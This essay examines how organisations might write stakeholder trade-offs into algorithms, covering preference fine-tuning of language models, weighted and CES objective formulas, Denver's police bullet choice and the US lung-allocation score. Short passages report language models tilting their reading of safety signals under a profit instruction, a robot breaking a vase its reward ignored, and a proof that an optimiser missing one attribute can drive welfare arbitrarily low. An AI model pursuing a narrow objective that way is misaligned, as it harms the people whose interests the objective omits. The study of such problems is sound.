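# Can algorithms be given values? Stakeholder trade-offs and contested judgements

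## What it means to give an algorithm a decision-maker's values

Many decisions in firms and public bodies help some people at the expense of others. When a manufacturer sets wages, prices and spending on pollution, it also decides how much its workers, customers, owners and neighbours benefit. Managers have usually made these trade-offs themselves, often without stating them, but organisations are now handing more of their decisions to software. Ivey Business School's *Businesses are ready to embrace AI decision making* (2026) cites a Gartner survey of 250 executives from November 2025, in which 17% said that their organisations use AI tools to help with decisions and 32% expected to do so within three years. Over a quarter expected AI systems to decide and act without human involvement. Economists, computer scientists and management scholars have begun to ask whether an algorithm can make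 the trade-offs that a particular decision-maker would have made, and whether it should.

### Facts and values in one decision

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, describe a model firm whose manager chooses how much to produce (which fixes the price), what wage to pay, and how much to spend on environmental and other benefits to society. In one of their cases only the wage is open. The manager has four options, here in order of the wage, with all figures in dollars:

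| Wage | Shareholders get | Employees get | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.07 | 2,029 | 446 | 2,475 |
| 8.03 | 1,564 | 912 | 2,476 |
| 8.19 | 1,486 | 989 | 2,475 |
| 11.32 | −31 | 2,507 | 2,476 |

Customers and society get the same amount in every row. Shareholders and employees together also get the same total, apart from rounding, so the options differ only in how they split that total between the two groups.

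Drawing up such a table requires answers to factual questions, such as how many units will sell at a given price and whether workers will stay at 7.07. Data and experience help answer these, and a forecast can turn out right or wrong. But even with the answers in the table, a manager still has to choose. A dollar more for employees is a dollar less for shareholders, and no forecast settles who ought to have it. Under the ranges that Foster and Rawski use for environmental spending, each unit of cost to shareholders brings society between 4.5 and 11 units of benefit, but the manager still needs a view on whether, and how far, owners should pay for their neighbours' gain.

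Two managers may accept every figure in the table and still choose different rows. When informed people disagree like this for moral reasons, rather than because they lack facts, the judgement is called contested.

A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests a decision affects. A decision rule is a procedure that gives an output for every case it may be given. For example, the rule "pay the lowest wage that workers will accept" picks the first row. Many algorithms get their decision rule from an objective function, a formula whose value the algorithm makes as large as it can. If the formula adds up the gains of several groups, each gain carries a weight, a number that sets how much one stakeholder's gain counts against another's. With equal weights on shareholders and employees, the four rows tie. A slightly higher weight on employees makes the algorithm pick the last row, where the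 shareholders make a loss, and a slightly higher weight on shareholders makes it pick the first. The form of the formula matters as well as the weights, because under plain addition no choice of weights makes either of the two middle rows the single best option, though many people would probably think them the sensible ones.

Facts and values are also harder to separate in a working system than in theory. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports 3,600 trials in which eight language models (programs that produce text by predicting the next word) assessed ambiguous safety signals. An instruction to maximise profit states a value, but it shifted the models' reading of the facts by 6.8 percentage points, even though it included warnings against needless escalation and against failing to raise real risks. With concrete costs listed on both sides, the shift was still 5.4 points.

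### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give the distinction an economist's form. Prediction, in their sense, uses known information to fill in what is missing about the state of the world. Judgement is the work of finding out what each action would be worth in each state. A decision-maker who has both picks the action $x$ with the highest expected payoff,

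$$\sum_{z} p(z)\,u(x,z),$$

where $z$ runs over the states that may turn out to be the true one, $p(z)$ is the forecast probability of each, and $u(x,z)$ is the payoff. Textbook decision theory takes $u$ as given. Agrawal and colleagues treat it as something that a person has to work out, at a cost in time and effort. Machine learning has made $p$ cheap; on their account it does nothing by itself to supply $u$.

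They illustrate this with a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank is unsure whether the payment is fraudulent, it needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to let a fraud through. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed fraud costs 200 dollars and a wrongful refusal costs 10. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than about a 5% chance of fraud. If a wrongful refusal costs 50 dollars instead, the threshold rises to 20%. The bank would therefore refuse a payment with a 10% chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second. The figure for a wrongful refusal also depends on which stakeholders the bank considers. It may count only the business it loses, or also the customer's embarrassment at the till.

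Radiology, another of their examples, has the same structure. A system that reads scans may estimate that a liver mass has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Someone still has to decide how to weigh an unnecessary biopsy against a missed cancer.

An algorithm can apply people's values without a person being present at every decision. Agrawal and colleagues argue that self-driving cars are possible because people can describe in advance what a car should do in each situation. Programmers encode that judgement, and the machine only has to recognise the situation. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will take the common cases, where people know the best action, and the very rare ones, where nobody can do better than a default, while people keep the cases in between. Even a fully automated decision therefore depends on a judgement that somebody made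 earlier, and that person may since have been forgotten.

The theory has a single decision-maker, so it cannot represent a disagreement between workers and owners over what $u$ should be. Agrawal and colleagues also assumed that, outside simple closed experiments, no AI could infer the payoffs a person has in mind. That was reasonable when they wrote it for a conference in 2017, but it is out of date now that developers routinely train models on people's expressed preferences.

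### Whom a firm should serve

In *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, Zingales traces the dispute over payoffs in business at least to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle argued for shareholders and E. Merrick Dodd for stakeholders in the *Harvard Law Review*.

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) made the best-known case for shareholders. He argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should generally make them as much money as possible, within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who holds down a price to fight inflation, or who cuts pollution further than the law and the firm's own interest require, spends other people's money. Friedman likened this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he thought was a job for governments. He also separated the factual question of how the executive could know that holding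 down a price would reduce inflation from the value question of how much cost he would be justified in imposing on owners, customers and workers if it did. Friedman's view allows that workers and neighbours matter, but he objected that nobody chose the executive to weigh their interests.

Much of the vocabulary on the stakeholder side comes from the management scholar R. Edward Freeman. Foster and Rawski use his definition of stakeholders as all those who can affect what an organisation sets out to achieve, or who are affected by its pursuit of those aims. Eric Orts makes a recent case for the stakeholder view in *We Need to Move Beyond Profit Maximization to Plural Business Purposes*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He accepts that a business must make profits, but points out that American law already lets managers sacrifice some of them for moral reasons. He also argues that an emergency such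 as climate change gives a firm obligations whether or not meeting them is profitable.

Boise State University's *Who is Milton Friedman* suggests that people may exaggerate the gap between the two camps. Friedman did not object to a company spending money on its town to attract good staff. But the overlap ends where one group's gain is another's loss, as in the wage table. There, Friedman's rule leads to the lowest wage that serves the owners. Freeman's definition includes the employees but does not specify how much they should get.

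A call to "balance" the interests does not help much. Taylor, in *So Many Stakeholders. How Do Companies Choose Who to Satisfy?*, calls this "impractical at best and disingenuous at worst", because a leader eventually has to choose whom to offend. Her examples include employees who want the firm to drop oil companies as customers and community leaders who want wages above the market rate. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* adds that stakeholder theorists have not agreed on any method for making the trade-offs, and leave them to management.

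Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that nobody can maximise in more than one dimension at once, so a firm that acts with a purpose needs a single objective. Jensen thought this should be the firm's total market value. The need for a single objective seems right, and it matters for algorithms because an optimiser needs one score to rank its options. The choice of market value needs a separate argument. Jensen's rests on the economic result that value-maximising firms also maximise social welfare, but this holds only where there are no monopolies and no externalities (costs or benefits to people outside a transaction, such as pollution). Rogge, in a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, replies that maximising value does not avoid trade-offs. A profit-only objective is itself a set of weights, with all the weight on shareholders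 and none on anyone else.

The law does not settle the matter for every firm either. Barker (2023) reports in *Shareholders or Stakeholders* that Dutch directors must take care over the interests of all stakeholders, while Belgian directors may consider other groups only to the extent that they affect the collective profit interest of shareholders. Directors in the two countries could therefore properly make different decisions from the same forecasts.

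### Writing values down and learning them from choices

A firm that has settled on a balance, or at least has a manager whose balance it trusts, can write that balance down as weights in a formula or as principles in words. Or it can leave the balance unstated and have an algorithm learn it from the manager's choices.

Preference learning, the second of these, fits a model to people's choices so that it predicts what they would choose in new cases. Much of it relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person chooses between two options. For example, a manager who prefers a wage of 8.19 to one of 7.07 gives up 543 dollars of the shareholders' money to give employees 543 more. Over that range, she values a dollar to employees more than a dollar to shareholders. If she also prefers 8.19 to 11.32, she declines to move about another 1,500 dollars to employees, so her priorities reverse somewhere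 between those two wages. With enough such answers, a statistical procedure can find the weights that make her choices most probable, allowing for some mistakes, and apply them to wages she has never considered. Foster and Rawski estimate weights in much this way, but from a language model's choices.

With language models, learning usually means fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Conitzer and colleagues, in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, describe two methods developers use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and training steers the model towards those preferences. In constitutional AI, people supply a list of high-level principles. Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, analyses fine-tuning as a process of social ordering. The preferences in the training data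 are those of particular people, so an organisation that adopts a finished model starts from priorities it did not choose. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) tests how a developer's training changes the order in which a model ranks shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability.

The two routes can also be combined. Foster and Rawski wrote down a formula for each of three kinds of firm and used it to find the best option in 10,000 made-up decisions. For every decision, they produced a preferred answer, which argued for the best option, and a rejected answer, which argued for another option picked at random. Fine-tuning made the preferred kind of answer more likely and the rejected kind less likely. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes a similar procedure, on the ground that a formula makes the intended behaviour more explicit than a word like "fairness",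 which different evaluators may apply differently. This is an advantage, but an explicit formula can still specify a bad balance.

### Whether the balance is right, and whether it stays right

Saying that an algorithm "has" an organisation's values combines three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a formula or a trained model can represent the organisation's balance between competing aims, so that it ranks new options as the decision-maker would. The second is whether anyone can find out what that balance is. The third is whether it is the right balance.

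Foster and Rawski's fine-tuning experiment bears on representation, because they chose the weights themselves (a quarter for each group, in one of their firms) and tested whether training would make the model's decisions reflect them. They did not have to discover what a real board wanted. They acknowledge that their method assumes that leaders can state coherent priorities in advance, whereas research on organisations suggests that values often emerge from argument among many people. Foster told Ivey Business School that most firms have not worked out what their values are, let alone stated them explicitly enough for a language model to follow.

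Even complete success at both tasks would not answer the third question. A model that copied a manager's choices perfectly would also copy her indifference to the neighbours. More data about the manager would make the copy more accurate, but would not justify imposing her trade-offs on an employee or a neighbour. On moral questions that divide a society, people may not even agree on how to judge whether a trade-off is right.

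A balance that suits one period may also not suit a later one. Barker describes how opinion about what companies are for has shifted back and forth over a long period. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court admonished Henry Ford for putting employees and customers too far ahead of shareholders' profits. By the 1970s a stakeholder view had become conventional among business leaders on both sides of the Atlantic, but the shareholder view returned in the 1980s and 1990s. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared in 1997 that a business exists principally to generate returns for its owners. In 2019 nearly 200 chief executives adopted a new statement that promised long-term value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

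Even an algorithm trained faithfully on the first statement would have conflicted with the second. Foster and Rawski's framework assumes fixed weights, so it cannot detect such a change. It is less clear whether the algorithm should have followed this one. Barker notes that sceptics saw the new language as cover for executives who wanted to escape accountability to their shareholders, and that the executives proposed no fundamental change to company law. Whoever maintained the algorithm would have had to decide whether society's expectations had changed or only the wording of the statement.

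## Writing a balance among stakeholders as a formula

An organisation that wants to write down its balance among stakeholders can use decision analysis, a field that developed in the 1960s to help people make complicated choices consistently. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the standard treatment of competing aims in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Their multi-attribute value theory applies to choices in which each option serves some aims well and others badly. It gives the conditions under which a single formula can rank the options as a particular person would.

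### The weighted sum

The simplest such formula is a weighted sum. An analyst lists the attributes of an option that matter, such as what employees get or how much pollution neighbours suffer, and converts each to a common scale. The scale usually runs from 0 for the worst outcome under consideration to 1 for the best. The value of an option $x$ is then

$$v(x) = w_1 v_1(x_1) + w_2 v_2(x_2) + \dots + w_n v_n(x_n),$$

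where $x_i$ is the outcome on attribute $i$, $v_i$ converts it to the common scale, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The conversion can be curved, so that the first 1,000 dollars of a pay rise count for more than the tenth.

Adding attributes up in this way assumes that a person's trade-offs between some of them do not depend on the levels of the others. Keeney and Raiffa call this mutual preferential independence. With three or more attributes, this condition and some technical ones guarantee that a weighted sum can reproduce the person's ranking. Two attributes require a further condition, and choices between uncertain outcomes require stronger ones.

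The assumption can easily fail. Suppose a manager thinks her workers should live about as well as the people around the factory. She will move money from owners to workers in a prosperous town but not in a poor one. Her trade-off between owners and workers depends on how the neighbours are doing, so no weighted sum over the three groups will match her choices. She could repair the formula by adding the gap between workers and neighbours as a separate attribute, but only if somebody notices that she cares about it.

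A weight also has meaning only relative to the range of outcomes it covers. Suppose a firm gives owners and neighbours a weight of 0.5 each, and among this year's options profit varies by 20 million dollars and damage to neighbours by 2 million. Each scale runs from the worst to the best of these outcomes, so 2 million dollars for the neighbours counts as much as 20 million for the owners, and a neighbour's dollar counts ten times as much as an owner's. Next year the firm considers a new plant, and the damage varies by 20 million. If the firm stretches the scale and keeps the weight at 0.5, a neighbour's dollar now counts the same as an owner's, although nobody's priorities have changed. Decision analysts therefore ask whether going from the worst to the best outcome on one attribute matters more than doing so on another, instead of asking how important the environment is.

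### A formula that can favour the middle

Foster and Rawski use a formula that economists call the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

$$U = \left(\sum_i \theta_i W_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $W_i$ is the welfare of group $i$, measured in money, $\theta_i$ is the group's weight, and $\rho$ controls how far a gain to one group can make up for a loss to another. The formula raises each group's welfare to the power $\rho$ and then takes a weighted sum. The outer power converts the result back into money without changing the ranking of the options. The independence assumption therefore still applies.

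When $\rho = 1$, the formula is plain addition. Below 1, an extra dollar counts for less the more a group already has. With equal weights, a dollar to employees counts $(W_{\text{shareholders}}/W_{\text{employees}})^{1-\rho}$ times as much as a dollar to shareholders. At the lowest wage in Foster and Rawski's example, shareholders get about 4.5 times as much as employees. An employee's dollar then counts about 2.1 times as much as a shareholder's if $\rho$ is 0.5, and about 1.5 times as much if $\rho$ is 0.75, the value Foster and Rawski gave their firm with equal weights.

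As $\rho$ falls towards zero, the formula approaches a weighted product of the groups' welfare. As $\rho$ falls without limit, the result comes to depend only on the worst-off group, regardless of the weights. When $\rho$ is above 1, the formula gives higher scores to lopsided outcomes. In their paper, Foster and Rawski require $\rho$ to be zero or more, which rules out the formulas closest to considering only the worst-off group. A firm that adopted this restriction for mathematical convenience would also be taking a moral position.

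The four wage options show how much depends on $\rho$. With payoffs in dollars, as in Foster and Rawski's sample task (multiplying them all by 100 would not change any ranking), three versions of the formula score them as follows:

| Wage | Shareholders | Employees | Sum with weights 0.6 / 0.4 | Sum with weights 0.4 / 0.6 | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.07 | 20.29 | 4.46 | **13.96** | 10.79 | 6.62 |
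| 8.03 | 15.64 | 9.12 | 13.03 | 11.73 | 6.97 |
| 8.19 | 14.86 | 9.89 | 12.87 | 11.88 | **7.00** |
| 11.32 | −0.31 | 25.07 | 9.84 | **14.92** | undefined |

The first weight in each pair is for shareholders. Plain addition still gives one extreme or the other. Adding square roots (the formula with $\rho = 0.5$ and equal weights, apart from a rescaling) gives 8.19, one of the two middle wages that plain addition could never give as the only best option.

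The square-root formula gives no score to the wage of 11.32, because shareholders lose 0.31 at that wage and a negative number has no real square root. Someone therefore has to decide how to treat losses. Foster and Rawski add the same constant to every group's welfare, large enough to make all the figures positive. The size of the constant can change the decision. With weights of 0.6 for shareholders and 0.4 for employees, the formula picks a wage of 8.03 if the constant is 1, which is enough to cover the shareholders' loss. But in Foster and Rawski's example, society also loses 15.63 under every option, so the constant has to be larger than that. With a constant of 16, the formula picks 7.07.

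The reason is that a large constant makes the groups look almost equally well off, which brings the formula closer to plain addition. Society's loss is the same at every wage, so it should not affect the wage, but it reduces what the employees get by just over half. Where zero is set matters for the same reason. Foster and Rawski measure employees' welfare from the lowest wage they would accept. A firm that measured from a living wage would get different ratios between the groups and might choose a different option.

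### Limits, priorities and lotteries

A weight allows any loss to one group if the gain to another is large enough. Many people think that some losses should be ruled out entirely. A hard limit does this by excluding every option that fails a test, however good it is otherwise. If the firm rules out a loss for shareholders, the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 lead to a wage of 8.19 instead of 11.32. Some formulas are dangerous without such a limit. Foster and Rawski's non-profit firm puts a weight of zero on shareholders, 0.4 each on employees and customers, and 0.2 on society, and these weights don't prevent it from spending itself into bankruptcy. The drawback of a limit is that it excludes an option that leaves shareholders a cent below zero but allows one that leaves them a cent above it.

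A strict priority rule ranks options by the first aim and considers the second only to break ties. A firm that put shareholders strictly first would pay a wage of 7.07 even if paying 8.03 would cost them only one cent. When outcomes are measured finely, ties almost never happen, so the groups lower in the order have almost no influence on what the firm does.

Weights, limits and priorities all produce the same choice whenever the case is the same. Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, argues that this is wrong for some trade-offs. Her example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. She compares four rules: kill fewer people, protect the passengers, show equal concern for everyone's survival, and recognise everyone's interests. She rejects the first because killing one person to save several, based on numbers alone, disrespects that person's humanity. She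 defends the fourth, under which the car divides the risk of harm among everyone exposed to it. In a workshop draft, Scharding writes that cars following this rule would "probably (but not automatically) kill fewer people".

One way to carry this out is a lottery in which each group's chance of being spared is proportional to its size. If the car must hit either one person or five, it would spare the five with a probability of 5/6 and the one with a probability of 1/6. The expected number of deaths is then about 1.7, compared with 1 if the car always spares the five. A formula that adds up expected welfare would always rank the lottery below sparing the five, because mixing a better option with a worse one lowers the average. Accepting Scharding's view therefore means holding that how the car decides matters morally, as well as who dies, and that it matters enough in this case to justify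 an expected increase of two-thirds of a death.

Scharding's procedure is less persuasive for most business decisions. Money can be divided, so a firm can compromise on a wage in a way that isn't possible in the car case. A lottery makes more sense when the harm can't be divided, such as when a firm must close one of two plants that employ 100 and 500 people. But her argument is about killing, and it is harder to argue that a firm fails to respect its workers' humanity if it closes the smaller plant because fewer people work there.

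### Choosing a police bullet in Denver

In the mid-1970s the Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed ammunition with a hollow-point bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents objected that hollow points cause worse injuries. Each side had its own ballistics experts, and the argument mixed facts with values. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman describe in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976) how they separated the two.

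Council members and other participants judged hypothetical bullets that differed in how well they stopped a person, how severely they injured, and how much they threatened bystanders. From these judgements the researchers worked out how much weight each participant gave to each consideration. Technical experts separately rated real bullets on the same three scales, without saying which bullet the city should buy. The researchers then multiplied the ratings by the weights and added the results. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in 1979 that the policymakers could not agree on weights, and that Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting the three considerations equally.

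The result was a hollow-point bullet that stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously or to threaten bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it. Both camps had assumed that a bullet that stopped people better must also do more harm, but the experts' ratings proved this wrong. Dawes explains that the danger to life depends largely on how deeply a bullet penetrates, while its stopping effect depends largely on the width of the entry wound.

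The study is a good example of why to keep facts and values apart, but a weak test of whether a formula can settle a dispute over weights. The winning bullet was better than the old one in all three respects, so it would have scored higher under any set of positive weights, and Denver did not have to accept more injury to get more stopping power.

### Ranking patients for donated lungs

Lung transplants in the United States are a harder test, because giving a lung to one patient means withholding it from another. In March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating donated organs, began ranking lung patients by a weighted sum. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains how the network's lung committee arrived at this formula.

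The old rules used strict priority. They sorted patients into 36 classes by distance, age and blood type, and ranked them individually only within a class. A very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor, with a compatible blood type, could not rank above a less urgent one 249 miles away with an identical type. To find out what balance these rules amounted to, the network commissioned the first analysis of the weights that would come closest to reproducing them for adult donors. The weights were 81% for distance, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for age.

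In an online exercise that closed in October 2020, the committee also asked the public to compare pairs of attributes and say which should count for more. A standard method, the analytic hierarchy process, turned the answers of the 196 participants into weights. They favoured children, survival on the waiting list, survival after a transplant, and patients whose biology makes them hard to match. Efficient placement, which had dominated the old rules, generally ranked low, except among respondents from the organisations that recover the organs. The participants were volunteers whom the network reached through its website, professional societies and patient groups, so they did not represent the American public. People can also easily compare two attributes without thinking about the range each one covers, and Keeney and Raiffa's theory implies that it is then unclear what their answers mean.

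The committee did not simply adopt the public's weights. It had researchers simulate ten sets of weights in two rounds, and could see what each would do. Some results from the second round were:

| Simulated rules | Deaths on the waiting list | Recipients dead within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| Efficiency 10%, the two survival measures equal | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
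| Efficiency 15%, the two survival measures equal | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| Efficiency 20%, the two survival measures equal | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| Efficiency 10%, waiting-list survival counts double | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |

The committee chose the second row. In the simulation, counting waiting-list survival double prevented another 29 deaths on the list but led to slightly more deaths after transplant. Equal weights were closer to what the public exercise had favoured.

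The final score has a maximum of 100 points. Waiting-list survival and survival after transplant are worth 25 each. Patient access is also worth 25, of which 20 go to candidates who joined the list before they turned 18 and 5 to people who once donated an organ. Biological disadvantages (blood type, height and antibodies that rule out many donors) are worth 15, and placement efficiency is worth 10. Miller and Alcorn report that respondents in the public exercise had given biological disadvantages about 40%.

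The effect of these weights also depends on the scale that turns a patient's condition into points for each attribute. For survival after transplant, the scale is a straight line over five years, on the ground that every day of life has equal value. The committee had first considered a straight line over one year. With the same weight of 25 points, an extra day of expected survival is worth 0.068 points on the one-year scale and 0.014 on the five-year scale, a drop of four-fifths.

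For waiting-list survival the scale is steeply curved. If $d$ is the number of days that a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, the points under the 2023 score were

$$25 \times \frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}.$$

For a patient near death, one day less to live is worth 0.23 points, as much as 17 days of expected survival after a transplant. For a patient who would probably live out the year, it is worth about 0.009. The committee considered this difference fair because a patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of her remaining chance each day, while one who can wait 100 days loses a hundredth.

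Such a formula implies answers to questions that most people would find hard to pose. For example, if a 17-year-old can expect to survive the whole year on the list, an adult who differs from him only in age and urgency gets the same score only when her expected survival drops to about 24 days. Anyone who finds that too long or too short has a reason to object to the 20 points for children or to the curve.

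### Correcting the lung score

The network soon had to change the score. Neeraj Sinha, who works at one of the network's member institutions, explains in a public comment on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that patients with blood type O unexpectedly began to get fewer transplants. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, and the simulations had underestimated how much they would lose when the old priority for identical blood types ended. In September 2023 the network changed the scale to give them the full 5 blood-type points, leaving the weight on blood type as it was.

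A larger correction came two years later. Organ recovery organisations were increasingly offering lungs out of the order the score produced. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, linked the rise to the new policy. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the network's board voted on 20 November 2025, under an emergency procedure, to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut all the others in proportion, so that each weight of 25% became 23.61%. The board aimed to shorten the distances lungs travel and so make the official order easier to follow. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

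The increase of five percentage points raised the weight on efficiency by half. The board also replaced the two old distance scales with a new one, and for some patients this matters much more. Under the formulas that OPTN published, a candidate 400 nautical miles from the donor hospital used to score 1.25 points more than one 1,000 miles away. The gap is now 9 points, about seven times as large. Between 100 and 400 miles, hardly anything has changed.

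The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) objects that the board voted without prior public comment and overrode its own expert committee, which had unanimously opposed the change. It also cites early modelling that suggests more deaths on the waiting list among high-risk patients who are hard to match. The 2021 simulations also projected nine more deaths at 15% than at 10%, though they used the old distance scales. Sinha argued that the board was giving up fairness to solve an operational problem, and that if efficiency had to get more points, they should come only from the 20 reserved for children. HRSA itself expected the change to reduce the out-of-order offers but not end them.

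Public comment closed on 3 July 2026. An August update from HRSA (2026) lists several decisions by the board but none on the lung score. The original design seems to have achieved much of what its authors hoped. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early national and multicentre analyses, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

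Lungs were meant to be the first of many organs allocated under this framework, which the network's board had adopted in 2018 for future organ allocation. But HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency told the network to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with the out-of-order offers. At the start of 2026, kidneys, livers and hearts were therefore still allocated under the older kind of rules, with sharp boundaries between classes of patients.

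### Jensen's objection

Jensen's 2001 case for a single corporate objective includes an objection to stakeholder theory that doesn't depend on choosing market value as that objective. He argues that a manager who is told to serve several groups, but not how much of one group's welfare to give up for another's, has in effect no objective. Nobody can hold her to account either, because whatever she does will benefit somebody. Jensen made the same objection to balanced scorecards, which report a firm's results on many measures without combining them. It would also apply to the Key Ethics Indicators that *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021) proposes for checking whether an algorithm fits a decision-maker's values, unless someone specifies how to trade one indicator against another.

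Logically, the objection is too strong. A decision-maker with several goals and no exchange rate between them can still reject any option that is worse than another for one group and better for none. In Denver, that was enough to reject the standard bullet. Freeman and other stakeholder theorists base their reply on cases like this. They say that a manager's main job is to find options that serve several groups at once, and that she stops looking too early if she treats their interests as fixed and opposed. When a trade-off is unavoidable, they say, she should make it and then work to improve the terms for all sides.

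That advice is sensible for a person, who can think of a fifth wage policy, but it does not help an algorithm that has to choose among four. In the wage example, any option that is better for one group is worse for the other, so no option can be ruled out and "serve both" gives no answer. Jensen is right about that case, and an organisation that automates its decisions will meet many like it. If the advice is to make the trade-off but does not explain how, the programmer has to choose the number.

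But his objection is to leaving the exchange rate unstated, and a stakeholder formula makes it explicit. A weighted sum over four groups is a single objective of the kind Jensen required. Foster and Rawski argue that it can also improve accountability, because if employees object to how a scheduling system affects their lives, managers can trace the decision to particular weights and reconsider them with the people affected. The lung score partly supports this. Patients and surgeons who opposed the 2025 change knew which points had moved, by how much and at whose expense, which would have been hard to work out under the 36 classes. However, the board asked for their objections only after it had put the new weights into effect.

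## What a written objective leaves out

The lung network has already revised its score twice, both times because of effects that its simulations had not shown. Careless drafting can cause such surprises, but there are also arguments that any written objective, however carefully drafted, will leave something out. These come from the study of contracts, the difficulty of measurement, and moral philosophy.

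### Gaps in contracts and in objectives

An ideal employment contract would state what the worker gets for every action in every situation. Nobody writes such contracts because people cannot think of every situation, working through the unlikely ones takes time and money, and terms are useless if no court can check whether the worker kept to them. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

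Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that programmers also have limited foresight and time, so the objective they write will be wrong for some cases they did not consider. An algorithm that only maximises that objective has nothing else to go by in those cases, so it will eventually do something the programmers would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot is rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward does not depend on the vase.

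The best reply comes from the same comparison, because people rely on contracts every day even though they are full of gaps. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will still walk around the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably be ashamed of breaking it. Courts and custom supply the terms that the contract omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict what the people around them would condemn, and to count that against doing it. They don't recommend building in a fixed list of norms, because the right answer depends too much on the situation. For example, if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody will care about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred.

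Language models have since learned a great deal about custom from text, and a current one would hardly need to be told about the vase. But this helps most where custom is settled. Nearly everyone agrees that movers should not break vases, but people disagree about how to balance the interests of workers and owners. Dutch and Belgian company law would strike that balance differently. Knowing that people disagree would not tell an algorithm which weight to use, even if it understood its society perfectly.

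Some gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may leave a term open because they expect to know more later, or because they trust a judge to settle any dispute over it. An organisation can do something similar by having its algorithm pass unfamiliar cases to a person, as long as the algorithm can detect them.

### Important things that are hard to measure

Even a firm that had thought of everything its objective should include would still have to measure those things. In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) point out that machine learning has to aim at measurable outcomes. A firm that relies on it will therefore tend to focus on what is easy to measure, such as share prices, turnover and short-term risks, and overlook what is harder to measure, such as effects on outsiders, ethical implications and long-term risks. Armour and Eidenmüller call this "dashboard myopia".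 Human managers suffer from it too, but an algorithm pursues its goal more rigidly than a manager would.

The problem gets worse as the number of aims grows. German law requires a company's management board to act in the "best interests of the company", which is vague enough to leave the board some discretion. Anyone who turned this into an objective function would have to decide how much the share price matters, over what period, which other goals count, how to measure each, and what to do when they conflict. A firm that serves only its shareholders has fewer of these questions to answer, although it still has to choose the period. A firm might therefore end up favouring shareholders because their interests are the easiest to write down.

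Armour and Eidenmüller propose a legal limit on the objectives of companies run by algorithms without human directors. The founders would have to declare that the algorithm's objective lies within a "corridor" of legally permitted ones, and the authorities would close down any company that left it. The proposal would not let officials admit only the algorithms they found socially acceptable, because the uncertainty this would create would deter risky but profitable investment.

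A corridor would rule out some balances, but a company could still choose a permitted objective and measure it badly. Armour and Eidenmüller also consider making companies pay for any unlawful damage their algorithms cause, even without negligence, and requiring them to insure against it. This would give companies a reason to avoid harms that lead to successful claims, but many effects that are hard to measure would also be hard to prove in court.

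One answer to the measurement problem is to measure more. Another is to reward the measurable part of a job less. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that employers may do better this way when another part of the job is hard to measure, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply their work to AI. For example, a school that pays teachers by their students' test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, and a fixed salary avoids this. Similarly, a designer might reward a self-driving car less for speed because consideration for other drivers is so hard to reward. This reduces performance somewhat on the measured aim, and the designer has to know that there is something unmeasured to protect.

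Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest rewarding an algorithm partly for the firm's wider results, such as its publicity or its success in recruiting staff. The algorithm would then avoid harming outsiders, but only when that harm also hurt the firm.

### How much an omission can cost

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that under certain conditions, even one omission from the objective makes a powerful optimiser harmful. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually means getting less of another. The algorithm's objective includes only some of the attributes and never changes, and the algorithm pursues it as far as it can.

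The theorem has two further conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of welfare, the person ends up at or below it if the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

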